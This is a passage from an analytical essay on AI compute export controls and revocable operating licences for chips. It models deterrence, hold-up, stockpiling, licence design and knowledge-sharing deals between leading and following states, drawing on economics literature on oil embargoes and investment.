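The compliance condition so far, g ≤ p × q × V, takes it for granted that a recipient which behaves well keeps its access. Let e be the chance that it loses access anyway, through a false accusation, a change of government or a quarrel about something else. A compliant recipient can then expect (1 − e) × V, while one that breaches expects g + (1 − p × q) × V. Compliance is at least as good when

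g ≤ (p × q − e) × V

With the earlier figures of p = 0.8, q = 0.5 and V = 100, raising e from 0 to 0.1 reduces the largest gain that the threat deters from 40 to 30. If e reaches 0.4, the threat deters nothing, because a recipient that keeps its promise is as likely to lose access as one that breaks it. These results assume that p × q covers every way in which a cheat might lose access. If an arbitrary cut-off could also hit a cheat that had escaped punishment, it would weaken deterrence less, and the limit at e = 0.1 would be 36.

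Stricter monitoring can therefore backfire. Suppose a supplier tightens its tests and catches 95% of breaches instead of 80%, but false alarms raise e from 0.1 to 0.2. The limit then drops from 30 to 27.5.

### How buyers judge the risk

Recipients cannot observe e directly, so they have to infer it from how the supplier treats its customers. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a case from June 2026, when the US Department of Commerce told Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. Companies and public bodies in allied countries had no notice of the shutdown and no redress under their contracts. The department was responding to what the models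 could do, and these customers had not broken a safety commitment.

The case concerned finished models rather than chips, and the worldwide shutdown was partly an accident of how Anthropic managed its accounts. Even so, anyone deciding whether to build on American technology would raise their estimate of e after such an event. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that access to frontier AI is a privilege that the producing state can withdraw in days. They recommend that other states negotiate guarantees of access, run models on hardware they control, keep open-weight models (whose trained weights anyone can download) as a hedge, and pool resources with their neighbours.

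They don't think most states can go much further. The cost of training at the frontier grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, and two countries control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier systems. A state can therefore distrust its supplier but have no alternative, in which case e and V are both high. This lets the supplier impose terms, but it gives the recipient little reason to honour them and encourages it to look for a way out.

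*Sovereignty in the digital era* (2025) treats sovereignty in practical terms, as continuous access to technology a state can depend on. It lists the political decisions of rival nations among the threats to that access, alongside droughts and storms. Its extreme example of lock-in is Ukraine, whose strategic autonomy suffered when Elon Musk, a private individual abroad, denied it access to a critical technology.

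Chip buyers have reacted in opposite ways. Tom's Hardware's *America's AI chip rules keep changing* (2026) reports that some companies are holding back from overseas data centres because a later rule might strand them. Kevin Wolf, a former US official in charge of export controls, said companies wonder whether a country they build in will be under embargo a month or a year later. "No one knows," he said. Other companies are hurrying to build before US policy changes. South-East Asia attracted more than $55 billion of investment in 2025, so fear of revocation has not stopped construction there.

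The theory of hold-up predicts the hesitation, but the haste also makes sense because revoking an export licence doesn't stop chips that have already arrived. A buyer who expects tighter rules should therefore take delivery as soon as possible. Rushing would achieve nothing if the chips needed an operating licence, because the supplier could still switch them off. Moving from export licences to operating licences would probably make some of the buyers who are now rushing reluctant to buy.

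The Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, reported in December 2024 that Saudi Arabia, facing American restrictions on advanced chips, was expanding joint ventures with Chinese companies such as Alibaba and had invested $400 million in the Chinese start-up Zhipu AI. These deals alone don't show how much the restrictions contributed, because Saudi Arabia might have wanted Chinese partners anyway.

American strategy gives buyers some reason to worry. The Carnegie Endowment found a school of thought in Washington that favours using AI exports to extract geopolitical and technological concessions. Its supporters include people who want international safety standards. The US could use the same power to cut off supply to demand better safety testing or a diplomatic favour, and buyers would find it hard to verify a promise to use it only for safety. They will discount any assurance they receive if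 they agree with Alexander Capri of the National University of Singapore, who told Tom's Hardware that US policy is now about "building dependence and reliance on America".

### When the recipient holds the chips

The buyer can also hold up the supplier. If the supplier ships its chips without an operating licence, it can afterwards withhold only future deliveries. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) argues for renting out chips in American data centres instead, on the grounds that a seller has no control over what customers do with chips they own.

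The danger is greater if the supplier's own companies have paid to build the data centre. According to the Carnegie Endowment's summary of his views, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner warns against putting such data centres in countries like the United Arab Emirates, because officials there could seize them if they believed a major breakthrough was close. Carnegie compares this to the nationalisation of British and American oil interests in the 1950s and Egypt's seizure of the Suez Canal in 1956.

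The economist Raymond Vernon named this pattern the obsolescing bargain in 1971. Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004), in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*, explain that a mining company can choose among several countries before it invests, so governments offer generous terms. Once the company has dug the mine, it can't leave, and the host government raises taxes, adds conditions or takes the mine over. When Chile nationalised its copper industry in 1971, the American company Anaconda received no compensation, but Kennecott, which had cultivated allies in Chile and abroad, recovered nearly the full value of its investment.

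Later research found much less of this in manufacturing, especially in high technology. In Mexico, the government had most power over foreign carmakers when they wanted to enter. The carmakers' position improved once local suppliers and dealers depended on them. The promise of further technology also kept the government interested. Eden and colleagues conclude that a bargain need not decay if the foreign company can keep making new investments that the host cannot easily copy.

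A data centre shares features with both the mine and the car factory. The building cannot be moved, and its chips run without their maker's permission, but a state that wants to stay near the frontier will need the next generation of chips. If that generation is worth 6 to the recipient, then V is 6 just before delivery, compared with 13 when an operating licence puts the whole data centre at risk. With p × q at 0.4, the supplier can deter a breach worth up to 2.4. Its leverage drops again right after delivery and recovers only as the following generation approaches, so a recipient planning a breach would do well to wait until just after a delivery.

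International law protects investors more than it did when Vernon was writing. *Obsolescence of the obsolescing bargain* observes that investment agreements now make it hard for governments to renegotiate natural-resource contracts, and advises governments to get the first contract right and provide for future events in it. Such agreements could help an American cloud company claim compensation for a seized data centre, but would not by themselves restore lost safety inspections.

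### What each remedy costs

Remedies for hold-up make it harder for the supplier to act arbitrarily, but most also make it harder to act after a real breach. A remedy that lowers e adds deterrence, but some of that gain is lost if it also lowers q or V. With p at 0.8, a fall of 0.1 in q cancels the gain from a fall of 0.08 in e.

A long licence is the simplest remedy. Suppose the supplier grants ten years and may revoke only for a proven breach. If e falls from 0.1 to 0.02 while the burden of proof lowers q from 0.5 to 0.4, the largest gain deterred stays at 30. The recipient is safer and so more willing to build, and the supplier loses no deterrence. If q falls to 0.3 instead, the largest gain deterred drops to 22. With a long term, the supplier also loses the main advantage of a licence that lapses, which is that officials who fear a breach need only decline to renew it.

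Klein and colleagues mention compulsory arbitration as a way to avoid the expense of litigation and of foreseeing every contingency. An arbitration panel could reduce false accusations, but hearings take time. If a hearing lasted six months, a recipient that kept its access might finish the forbidden training run before the panel ruled, while a supplier allowed to suspend access could again inflict six months of losses on an innocent recipient. Suspending only the largest training runs would be a reasonable compromise, provided the chips or inspectors can distinguish those runs from ordinary work.

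A supplier can also reassure the recipient by posting a hostage. *Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983) describes commitments as reciprocal acts that safeguard a relationship, and a hostage in this sense is something valuable that a party forfeits if it breaks its word. The supplier might deposit 100 with a neutral bank, payable to the recipient if the recipient loses access without having breached. A compliant recipient is then fully insured, and the limit returns to 40. But if one in four cheating recipients that lose access persuade the arbitrators that they were innocent and collect the deposit too, the limit falls back to 30, the same as without the deposit. A supplier afraid of losing 100 will also hesitate to revoke access when its evidence is good but not conclusive, which lowers q.

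Data centres that the supplier's companies own on the recipient's soil are a cruder kind of hostage, since the recipient can seize the buildings if the supplier wrongly withholds the keys. But the recipient can also seize them after a justified revocation, so the supplier has to weigh the added risk of retaliation. The recipient also has a reason to hold back, because seizing one company's data centre would alarm every other company it hoped to attract.

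A guaranteed minimum of compute protects the investment directly. In the data-centre example, if the supplier irrevocably guarantees enough compute to earn 10 of the 15, the recipient recovers its costs whatever happens. The supplier can then take away only 5, which was V before construction. A guarantee large enough to make building safe therefore also removes all the leverage that building created. The threat deters breaches worth up to 2, as it did before construction, rather than up to 5.2.

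A guarantee might work better if it covered particular uses. Woodward and Rogoyski propose that states run models on hardware they control. This would keep existing services going, and a supplier worried mainly about new training runs could accept it without giving up much. Aarne and Petrie consider a similar arrangement for the models themselves. A leading state could share a trained model with other states' chips in a form that it could not later retract, while hardware protections kept the weights secret. The recipients could keep using that model even if the supplier refused them the next one.

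### Who signs the key

The remaining remedy is to divide control of an operating licence among several states. Aarne and Petrie describe a mutual veto in which each bloc can disable much of the others' AI compute. They don't expect anyone to use the veto regularly. The scheme relies on the threat of hold-up for stability, because that threat would give states that are falling behind enough leverage to make the leaders slow down or share technology.

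It would also expose every data centre to several governments at once. Hart and Moore's theory suggests that when two parties can each deny the other the use of an asset, both invest less in it. Aarne and Petrie identify a related risk in the hardware. A bloc that builds the licensing mechanism for another bloc's chips could hide a flaw in it and use that flaw to restrict the chips. They propose running everything through two security processors, one made by each bloc, and locking the device if the outputs disagree. This guards against a secret back door, but it also lets either bloc lock the device by making its own processor give the wrong output.

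The opposite rule would let a chip run if any one of several states signed for it. This would prevent one hostile government from shutting down a compliant recipient, but it would also let one lenient government keep a cheat's chips running. Suppose three states hold keys, and each independently refuses to sign for a compliant recipient 10% of the time and for a detected cheat 50% of the time. With p at 0.8 and V at 100, the choice of signing rule makes a large difference. The last column applies the same risk to the data centre that costs 10, assuming a recipient that loses its licence gets only the salvage value of 2.

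| Signatures needed | Chance that a compliant recipient loses access (e) | Chance that a detected cheat loses access (q) | Largest gain deterred | Expected profit on the data centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, from a single supplier | 10% | 50% | 30 | 3.7 |
| Any one of three | 0.1% | 12.5% | 9.9 | 5.0 |
| Any two of three | 2.8% | 50% | 37.2 | 4.6 |
| All three | 27.1% | 87.5% | 42.9 | 1.5 |

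Accepting any one of the three keys gives the recipient almost perfect assurance but removes most of the threat. Requiring all three makes the threat strongest, but a slightly less profitable project would then not be worth building. Requiring two of the three improves on a single supplier in both respects, because two governments are less likely to make the same arbitrary decision than one is to make it alone.

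That advantage depends on the three governments judging independently. If they are close allies who always vote together, three keys work like one. If one of them is the recipient's patron and always signs, a recipient that cheats never loses access under the any-one rule. Under the two-of-three rule, it loses access only when both other governments refuse, so q falls to 25% and the largest gain deterred drops to 19. China would be unlikely to accept a scheme in which neither it nor a friendly state held a key, so the choice of keyholders would probably be as hard to negotiate as the safety commitment.

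## Stockpiles and substitutes

Whoever holds the keys, a recipient can prepare to lose them. It can build up reserves that keep its data centres running through a cut-off, or it can develop a replacement for the supplier's chips. Suppose losing access costs the recipient v a month, a replacement takes H months to arrive, and its reserves last T months. The recipient goes short only in the months between, so

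V = v × (H − T)

and V is zero if T exceeds H.

If v is 10 and H is 18 (invented figures), V is 180 without reserves, 120 with six months of reserves and 60 with twelve. With the earlier values of p = 0.8 and q = 0.5, the threat of revocation deters breaches worth up to 72, 48 and 24 respectively. A recipient tempted by a breach worth 35 would therefore keep its promise with six months of reserves and break it with twelve. Taking a month off H has the same effect as adding a month to T, so the recipient can do whichever is cheaper.

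Reserves may also lower q, because revocation prevents less harm if the recipient can finish a forbidden training run on its reserves, as it could on a rival's chips. If q fell to 0.25, the largest gain deterred with a twelve-month reserve would be 12.

The formula understates V if the replacement is worse than the original. Suppose home-made chips restore only 70% of what the recipient lost. The recipient then keeps losing 3 a month after month 18. Over the next two years this adds 72, which raises V with six months of reserves from 120 to 192. Reserves also cover less as demand grows. Ahn (2007) notes in *The U.S. Strategic Petroleum Reserve and Cartel Deterrence* that an oil reserve shrinks relative to consumption as the economy grows, even if nobody draws on it. Compute needs grow much faster than oil consumption. If they double every year, a stock of chips that meets all of this year's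 needs will meet half of next year's.

### Embargo reserves in economics

Arab oil exporters stopped selling to the United States and the Netherlands in 1973–74. In response, importing countries founded the International Energy Agency and agreed to keep oil in storage. *Strategic Stocks Weaken Threat of Oil Export Cuts* (Tippee, 2006) reports that the agency's 26 members held 4.1 billion barrels by 2006, and concludes that export cuts had lost much of their leverage.

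Economists started working out how such reserves change the game between buyer and seller. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1977), in *Stockpiling Strategies and Cartel Prices*, imagine a cartel that sells to one importing country over two periods. In each period the cartel sets a price and consumers buy what they want at that price. The importing government can buy extra in the first period and release it in the second. Production and storage cost nothing, and neither side can bind itself to a threat. If consumers would take K units at a price of zero, a measures how quickly demand falls as the price rises, and S is the reserve, the cartel's most profitable price in the second period is

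(K − S) / 2a

A larger reserve lowers the second-period price because the cartel has fewer customers left. If both sides discount the future at 5%, the government stores 27.6% of K and the second-period price falls by 27.6%. The first-period price rises by 3.4% because the cartel knows the government is buying. The importing country gains 7.7% overall, and the cartel's revenue rises by 6%.

In Nichols and Zeckhauser's model, the cartel always gains from stockpiling, because it could keep charging its usual price and at worst would receive some of its money sooner. The model leaves out politics, so the cartel has no leverage to protect. With chips, however, a chipmaker profits from selling the stockpile that weakens its government's threat. A government that wanted to preserve V would have to restrain its own exporters.

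The result changes if the cartel can commit to selling nothing in the second period unless the importer buys a reserve of a specified size at a high first-period price. The importer then ends up much worse off than if stockpiling had been impossible. A reserve protects a buyer against a seller who can't make binding threats. Most governments can't make them, though an automatic operating licence might come closer to one.

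Crawford, Sobel and Takahashi (1984), in *Bargaining, Strategic Reserves, and International Trade in Exhaustible Resources*, observe that competition doesn't fully determine the price of oil and that nobody can enforce a long-term delivery contract across national borders. Under those conditions, a country's ability to withstand an embargo influences the terms it gets, so a reserve can pay for itself even if no embargo happens. A state about to negotiate a compute licence would have the same reason to stock up first. Some states bargain openly for a reserve, as India did with reactor fuel.

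Ahn goes further and argues that a large enough American oil reserve could deter the OPEC cartel from restricting supply at all. If OPEC cut production, the United States would release oil, which would lower the price and reduce OPEC's profit. It could do this only a limited number of times before the reserve ran out, and OPEC would know how many. A stockpile of chips protects the recipient but gives it no similar way to hurt the supplier, because releasing old chips would barely affect the market for new ones.

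### Why announcing a threat invites hoarding

How much a country stockpiles depends partly on how much stockpiling raises the price. In *Embargo Threats and the Management of Emergency Reserves*, Bergstrom, Loury and Persson (1985) considered a small country that buys its reserve at a world price it cannot affect. This assumption fits a minor chip buyer better than it fits China. In *Storage and Security of Supply in the Medium Run*, Chaton, Creti and Villeneuve (2008) instead let stockpiling raise the price.

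Their example is natural gas. Each year there is a known chance, λ, that supply will fall for good and the price will jump. Traders store gas if the expected gain covers the interest on the money they tie up. Ignoring the cost of storage, this is worthwhile when

crisis price / normal price > (r + λ) / λ

where r is the interest rate. With r at 5% and a one-in-twenty chance of a crisis each year, traders store gas only if a crisis would more than double the price. Now suppose a foreign government makes a threat that raises the chance to one in five. A price rise of 25% is then enough to make storing worthwhile. If a crisis would triple the price, the most that traders would store, which is about eight years of protection before the threat, grows to more than seventeen.

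Traders who know the date of a supply disruption well ahead start stockpiling at a certain point before it and buy faster as it approaches. If the warning comes after that point, the price jumps at once. A supplier that announces stricter chip controls for the spring should therefore expect heavy orders the winter before.

Chips lose value in storage faster than gas does. If a stored chip loses 30% of its value a year, that loss acts like extra interest and, at a one-in-five risk of a cut-off, raises the threshold for stockpiling from 1.25 to 2.75. Storing idle chips therefore makes sense only against a severe cut-off. But a recipient can use its extra chips straight away, in which case the reserve costs much less.

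Smith (1988), in *East-West Trade, Embargoes, and Expectations*, saw the same logic in the Cold War. Soviet trade statistics from the 1970s suggest a deliberate effort to reduce reliance on Western technology, but not on Western grain. One explanation Smith offers is that Soviet planners expected the United States to use technology for political leverage. Smith concludes that an embargo works best for a country with a reputation for not using embargoes, and that the United States had instead acquired a reputation for imposing ineffective ones.

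Revocable licences only deter a recipient that expects the supplier to revoke, but expecting to lose access also gives recipients a reason to stockpile. This conflict is less serious if a recipient means to keep its promise, because it then worries about e, the chance of losing access despite complying. If e is close to zero, it has little reason to pay for a reserve, however certain revocation would be after a breach. A supplier with a record of cutting off customers over unrelated disputes pushes even honest recipients to stock up, and they could later use those reserves to cheat.

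### Delivered chips and unlocked chips

When a supplier relies on export licences, every chip it has delivered is part of the recipient's reserve. How many months those chips last depends on what the recipient wants to do with them. A fleet bought in 2026 may serve ordinary customers for years, so T is long and losing new deliveries hardly matters. The same fleet might be adequate for frontier training for only a year.

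Operating licences would let the supplier cut off delivered chips too, but only those with a lock. Unlocked chips sold before the scheme began would keep running after a cut-off, which would reduce the harm rather than just delay it, as a fuel tank does. If 30% of the recipient's compute is unlocked, it loses 7 a month instead of 10. With six months of other reserves, V then falls from 120 to 84 and the largest gain deterred from 48 to about 34.

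Aarne and Petrie suggest starting with a census of existing chips, based on chip makers' records and government registries. Owners would then register their unlocked chips and submit to random inspections, and the authorities would recall some chips to fit them with controls. Aarne and Petrie expect good coverage, since a few multinational companies hold most of these chips in a limited number of large data centres. They don't expect perfect coverage, because a government could press its companies to falsify their records. The hidden chips might provide compute comparable to that of gaming hardware, which Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt.

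Some existing chips could get a lock without going back to the factory. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, proposes adding one by updating the firmware, the basic software that a chip loads when it starts. Owners would have little reason to install the update voluntarily, so Petrie suggests making it a condition of the warranty or of favourable treatment for future export licences. That works on customers who still want to buy, but a state already planning to do without the supplier could decline the update and keep its unlocked chips. Announcing a future lock would also make unlocked chips more attractive in the meantime, for the reasons Chaton and colleagues give.

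### Hoarded licences

Operating licences can also be stockpiled digitally. In Petrie's design, each licence is a small signed file that allows one specific chip to run for a set number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. The chip counts its cycles and halts when they run out, unless it finds another unused licence in its memory. Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at two billion cycles a second would use up in about six days.

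Petrie would ideally let each chip store several licences, so that a late renewal doesn't interrupt its work. But an owner who had saved thirty of the sample licences could keep a chip running for nearly six months after the regulator stopped issuing them. Petrie proposes making owners prove that their chips have used their earlier licences before they can have more. The proof would be an attestation, a report on the chip's state that the chip signs with a secret key. A supplier could then limit each chip to the licence in use and one spare.

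To reject a licence it has already used, a chip must keep a record that its owner can't erase. Petrie suggests fuses that the chip can burn only once, but a chip may have just tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence burns one fuse, a chip with 100 spare fuses and a working life of five years needs licences that last about 18 days, while a chip with 20 needs licences that last about three months. With fewer fuses, the supplier has to issue longer licences, and these give the chip's owner a larger reserve of licensed computing time.

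For chips without suitable memory, Petrie instead proposes that the chip request permission each time it starts and again after a set amount of work. Each request contains a random number, so an old answer won't satisfy a new request. The owner therefore can't stockpile permissions, but also has no buffer if the regulator's server fails.

### How long a licence should run

If a recipient may hold one spare licence, the length of that licence sets its digital reserve. A one-month licence lets it keep computing for a month after a refusal, and a one-year licence for a year. This favours short terms, but they require more licensing decisions, and each is an opportunity for a mistake or an unrelated dispute.

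If each renewal decision has a 1% chance of wrongly refusing a compliant recipient, the chance of at least one wrongful refusal in a year is 1% with annual licences and about 11% with monthly ones. The table below combines both effects, using the condition g ≤ (p × q − e) × V. It sets v at 10, H at 18 and p × q at 0.4, and assumes no other reserves.

| Licence length | V | Chance of wrongful loss in a year (e) | Largest gain deterred |
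|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 178 | 40.7% | 0 |
| One month | 170 | 11.4% | 48.7 |
| Three months | 150 | 3.9% | 54.1 |
| Six months | 120 | 2.0% | 45.6 |
| One year | 60 | 1.0% | 23.4 |

Three months is the best of these terms. Weekly licences leave the recipient almost no reserve, but they deter nothing because e is then higher than p × q. This ranking depends on what causes wrongful refusals. If they come from elections or trade disputes, the risk depends on when those events happen, not on the number of renewals, and shorter terms raise it much less than the table suggests. If they come from clerical errors, automating routine renewals would help.

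Short terms have drawbacks even when nobody makes mistakes. *Short-Term Contracting and Strategic Oil Reserves* (Clifford and Crawford, 1987) models two countries that trade oil with perfect foresight and fully enforceable contracts, but no contract can commit them beyond its own term. Compared with long contracts, this leaves the countries less able to smooth consumption over time, and they tend to extract oil more slowly. A recipient on three-month licences would likewise have trouble planning a data centre meant to run for years, as the discussion of hold-up suggested.

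### Chinese purchases and Chinese chips

Chinese companies have stocked up in roughly the way these models predict. The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered around 100,000 of Nvidia's A800 chips, worth about $1 billion, for delivery that year, and a further $4 billion of chips for 2024. Nvidia had made the A800 to comply with the American limits of 2022, and buyers feared that new rules would soon cover it. The rules came in October 2023, before the 2024 deliveries could start. A supplier can therefore limit stockpiles by giving little notice, because buyers can hoard only what factories have had time to make.

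Smuggling then partly replaced legal purchases. Aarne and Petrie take this as a sign that the 2023 rules covered the right chips, since buyers could no longer get around them legally. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. That range is too wide for anyone to say confidently how many months the smuggled chips add to T. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, which adds to T for as long as the provider keeps the account open.

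Chinese production affects H. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei, the country's leading designer of AI chips, planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025. In September 2026 Huawei brought forward its next generation, the Ascend 960. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the training version will arrive three quarters earlier than planned. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) gives the dates as the first quarter of 2027 for the 960DT and the third quarter for the 960PR.

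If all nine months were subtracted from H in the running example, it would fall from 18 to 9. With six months of reserves, V would drop from 120 to 30 and the largest gain deterred from 48 to 12. Subtracting all nine months is probably far too generous to Huawei, because launching a chip does not mean it can deliver hundreds of thousands of them. Peddie reports that Huawei admitted it could not make enough to meet demand. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) adds that Huawei's chips still trail Nvidia's best, although the company is narrowing the gap by linking many of them into large clusters and making its own memory.

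Huawei's chairman Eric Xu has also said that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to *Глава Huawei* (2026), a Russian report by ServerNews. This is weaker evidence of a substitute than it sounds, because American rules keep Nvidia's best products out of China. Huawei can therefore lead that market while supplying much less computing power than Chinese companies would buy if they could. Sales abroad would be better evidence, since foreign customers can often choose between suppliers. The Straits Times reports that Huawei is exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt.

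Oil importers found substitutes more easily. When Arab states withheld oil in 1967, the United States and Britain bought it from other countries, according to the Strauss Center's *Oil as a Weapon*. Oil from different suppliers is largely interchangeable, whereas a laboratory that changes chips may have to rewrite its software.

### Doing more with fewer chips

Better algorithms can substitute for missing hardware. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, if a thousand chips need a month to train a model today, the same chips could train an equally capable one in five days a year from now. A recipient that loses its supply of new chips but keeps up with the research can therefore keep training better models on the hardware it has.

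Even without further gains in efficiency, a state may be able to hoard enough chips for a large training run. Executive Order 14110 had asked for extra scrutiny of runs above 10²⁶ operations. Finishing a run of that size in three months takes about 32,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and are busy 40% of the time. Grunewald and Fist's median estimate of the number of chips smuggled in a single year is more than four times that. The smuggled chips are surely scattered among many owners, and some are slower models, but a determined government could perhaps gather enough of them for such a run. If so, cutting off new deliveries would not by itself prevent it.

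Laboratories also need compute to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms, so a state short of chips may have to wait for others to publish. Aarne and Petrie argue that most efficiency gains also help those with more chips, who therefore stay ahead and can use their stronger models to build defences. This reassures a supplier that wants to keep its lead, but not one that wants to prevent a dangerous capability from existing at all.

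### Buying time or speeding up substitution

Defenders of chip controls say the controls gain time, and the Soviet precedent gives them some support. Smith quotes a 1983 report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, which found that the Soviet Union could have produced all but a few Western technologies itself, "albeit with delays". The report's point was that export controls had limited power, but delays might be enough for someone who wants a few more years for safety research.

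Critics reply that controls speed up the search for a substitute. Arad and Hillman's *Embargo Threat, Learning and Departure from Comparative Advantage* sets out the theory, with the example of whether Israel should build its own warplanes. A small country can import a good more cheaply than it can make it, but its supplier may later impose an embargo. Producing at home loses money now, but the practice lowers the country's costs if the embargo comes. The government should expand home production until the loss on the last unit equals the expected benefit of the practice, so it should produce more when an embargo is more likely.

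In Arad and Hillman's model, a promise of cheaper imports in future has no effect on this decision, because the practice is useful only under an embargo, when the country can't buy the imports at any price. A supplier who wants to slow a recipient's chip industry would therefore do better to make supply more certain than to offer a discount on next year's chips. Arad and Hillman also assume that home producers never become competitive in a free market. If Huawei can win export customers, China has a further reason to invest that their model leaves out.

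Reserves don't remove the pressure to find a substitute either. *Optimal management of strategic reserves of nonrenewable natural resources* (Bahel, 2011) finds that an oil importer facing embargoes has a growing incentive to develop an alternative as its reserves run down. A recipient with only a few months of compute left would put everything it could into H.

Controls can keep a rival short of chips while speeding up its development of substitutes. Suppose H starts at 18 months, T stays at 6, and Chinese progress shortens H by one month a year without a threat and by three months a year with one. After four years, V would be 80 without the threat and zero with it. With the threat, the supplier would have kept its rival short of chips for four years but would have no leverage left to enforce an agreement. Nobody knows the true rates. China wanted its own chip industry well before 2022,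 so some of Huawei's progress would have happened without the controls.

The Chinese record may also overstate how much substitution a revocable licence would provoke. Current American controls deny China the best chips however carefully its companies test their models. Since no safety commitment would make its supply more secure, investing in substitutes is the obvious response. China would have less reason to do so if a licence reliably continued for as long as the recipient kept its commitments. But Chinese officials would be hard to convince that such a licence was on offer, and they would probably keep funding Huawei in the meantime.

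## Formal models of deals between technological rivals

The compliance condition, g ≤ p × q × V, covers a breach at a single moment. A deal between rivals lasts for years, and in that time the recipient may catch up with the supplier or fall further behind. Either change alters what the recipient could gain by cheating and what it would lose if cut off, and may also alter how much the supplier wants the deal. Researchers have modelled several such deals, and four of the models are closely relevant to compute licences, although none includes one.

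### Paying a rival in knowledge

A state that leads in AI could try to keep a rival out of the race by giving it money or knowledge. In a preliminary draft, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) find that giving knowledge can work in cases where giving money does not.

In their model, two states build up knowledge of AI one discovery at a time. In each period, a state decides whether to fund research, which has a fixed chance of producing a discovery and a separate chance of causing an accident that harms both states. A state earns more from a discovery that its rival lacks than from one they share. Eventually, a discovery at the frontier turns out to be transformative AI, a breakthrough that ends the race, benefits the state that makes it and harms the other. Neither state knows in advance which discovery it will be.

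At the end of each period, the state that is ahead (the leader) can pass some of its knowledge to the one behind (the follower). Under the deal, the follower stops its research, and the leader hands over one old discovery for each new one it makes, so the gap between them stays constant. If either breaks these terms, both race from then on. The deal guarantees that the leader reaches transformative AI first. The follower gets a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research, and both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

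If the leader pays the follower money not to race, it keeps its discoveries to itself and the gap grows. Suppose the follower would give up racing anyway once it was six discoveries behind. The leader would then have no reason to keep paying, so the follower does better to start racing at a gap of five, while it still has a chance. The leader foresees this and stops paying at four. The same reasoning applies at every smaller gap, so the two states never make the deal. Sharing knowledge avoids this problem because the gap stays the same. The follower can resume racing at any time, and the leader has to keep sharing to prevent that.

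Payments hold for some of the model's parameter values, including some for which sharing fails. They break down when discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably still far off, because the follower can then predict fairly well when the payments will stop.

### Why the gap can be too small or too large

Sharing also fails if the gap between leader and follower is too small or too large. In one of Stafford and Trager's numerical examples, a period of research has a 40% chance of producing a discovery, and each discovery at the frontier has a 10% chance of being transformative. The follower breaks the deal if the gap is one discovery, and the leader breaks it if the gap is three or more. Both keep it only if the gap is two.

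Rough arithmetic with their figures shows why. If a period of research costs 1, winning the race instead of losing it is worth about 43. A follower that keeps the deal saves about 14 in research and accidents, so it races only if its chance of winning is above 33% (14/43). A leader that withholds a discovery gains about 9 from having it to itself, but loses about 3 through accidents once the follower starts experimenting. The net gain is 6, so the leader keeps sharing only if its chance of losing a race would be at least 14% (6/43).

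| Gap in discoveries | Follower's chance of winning if it starts a race | Leader's chance of losing if it withholds a discovery | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 24% | Follower races |
| 2 | 24% | 17% | Both keep the deal |
| 3 | 17% | 12% | Leader withholds |

The leader's percentages are lower because withholding a discovery widens the gap by one before the race begins.

Higher stakes make this deal easier to reach, because the leader is willing to share at a lower chance of losing. If losing the race reduced a side's payoff by 1 per period, instead of the 4 in the example, winning would be worth only about 17. The leader would then share only if its chance of losing were at least about 35%, and its chance is lower than that at every gap in the table.

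If the everyday benefits of AI are small, a follower that is far enough behind gives up without any deal, and there is no race. As those benefits grow, both states have more to gain from breaking a deal, until eventually no deal can hold, however large the gap between them.

*The IAEA Solution* takes its title from the nuclear agency because Stafford and Trager see the same pattern in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They argue that the superpowers offered civilian nuclear help because several states were almost able to build a bomb, and that most others were far enough away to prefer the help. The historical evidence is mixed. They cite the historian Dane Swango, who denies that the treaty was such a bargain, and studies finding that states that received civilian help were more likely to pursue weapons.

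### Access that the leader can take back

A leader can take back compute, unlike knowledge it has shared. Stafford and Trager mention in a footnote that a leader might let a follower use its technology without explaining how it works, for instance through an API, an interface that passes requests to a model on someone else's computers. They list this option beside cash payments but do not model it. Rented compute and chips with operating licences seem to belong in the same group.

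The arithmetic above suggests that the leader could gain by cutting off a follower that has kept its promise. Suppose the gap is two discoveries, and the follower's laboratories depend so heavily on the leader's chips that a cut-off would set them back by another two. The leader's chance of losing the race if it breaks the deal then falls from 17% to about 8%. That is below the 14% needed for it to keep the deal, so the leader does better by cutting the follower off. In the earlier sections' terms, making access fully revocable raises V, which deters the recipient from cheating, but it also raises e, the chance that a compliant recipient loses access anyway.

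If this inference is right, a supplier that wants its promise of access believed should leave the recipient with something the supplier cannot withdraw, such as delivered chips, downloaded models or a domestic chip industry. These seemed to weaken the supplier's leverage, but they also give it a reason to keep supplying. The supplier may have other reasons that are not in the model, including revenue and its reputation with other customers.

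The model also lacks several other features of a licence. The leader promises to share but not to restrain its own research, and it then builds transformative AI by itself. That resembles a licence under which only the recipient makes a safety commitment, and a rival great power would probably refuse such terms. The model also has no chips, sunk investments or stockpiles, and the only punishment is a return to racing.

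The model's results on detection are more encouraging. In one extension, the follower can do research in secret, and the leader learns of it only if the follower causes an accident or starts using its discoveries openly. The deal still holds for some parameter values, because the follower would rather receive free knowledge than pay for research that will probably not win the race. In those cases g is zero or negative, so the deal holds even if p is low. The extension also shows why a deal is harder when transformative AI seems close: secret research is then more likely to succeed before anyone notices it.

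### Early deals and late deals

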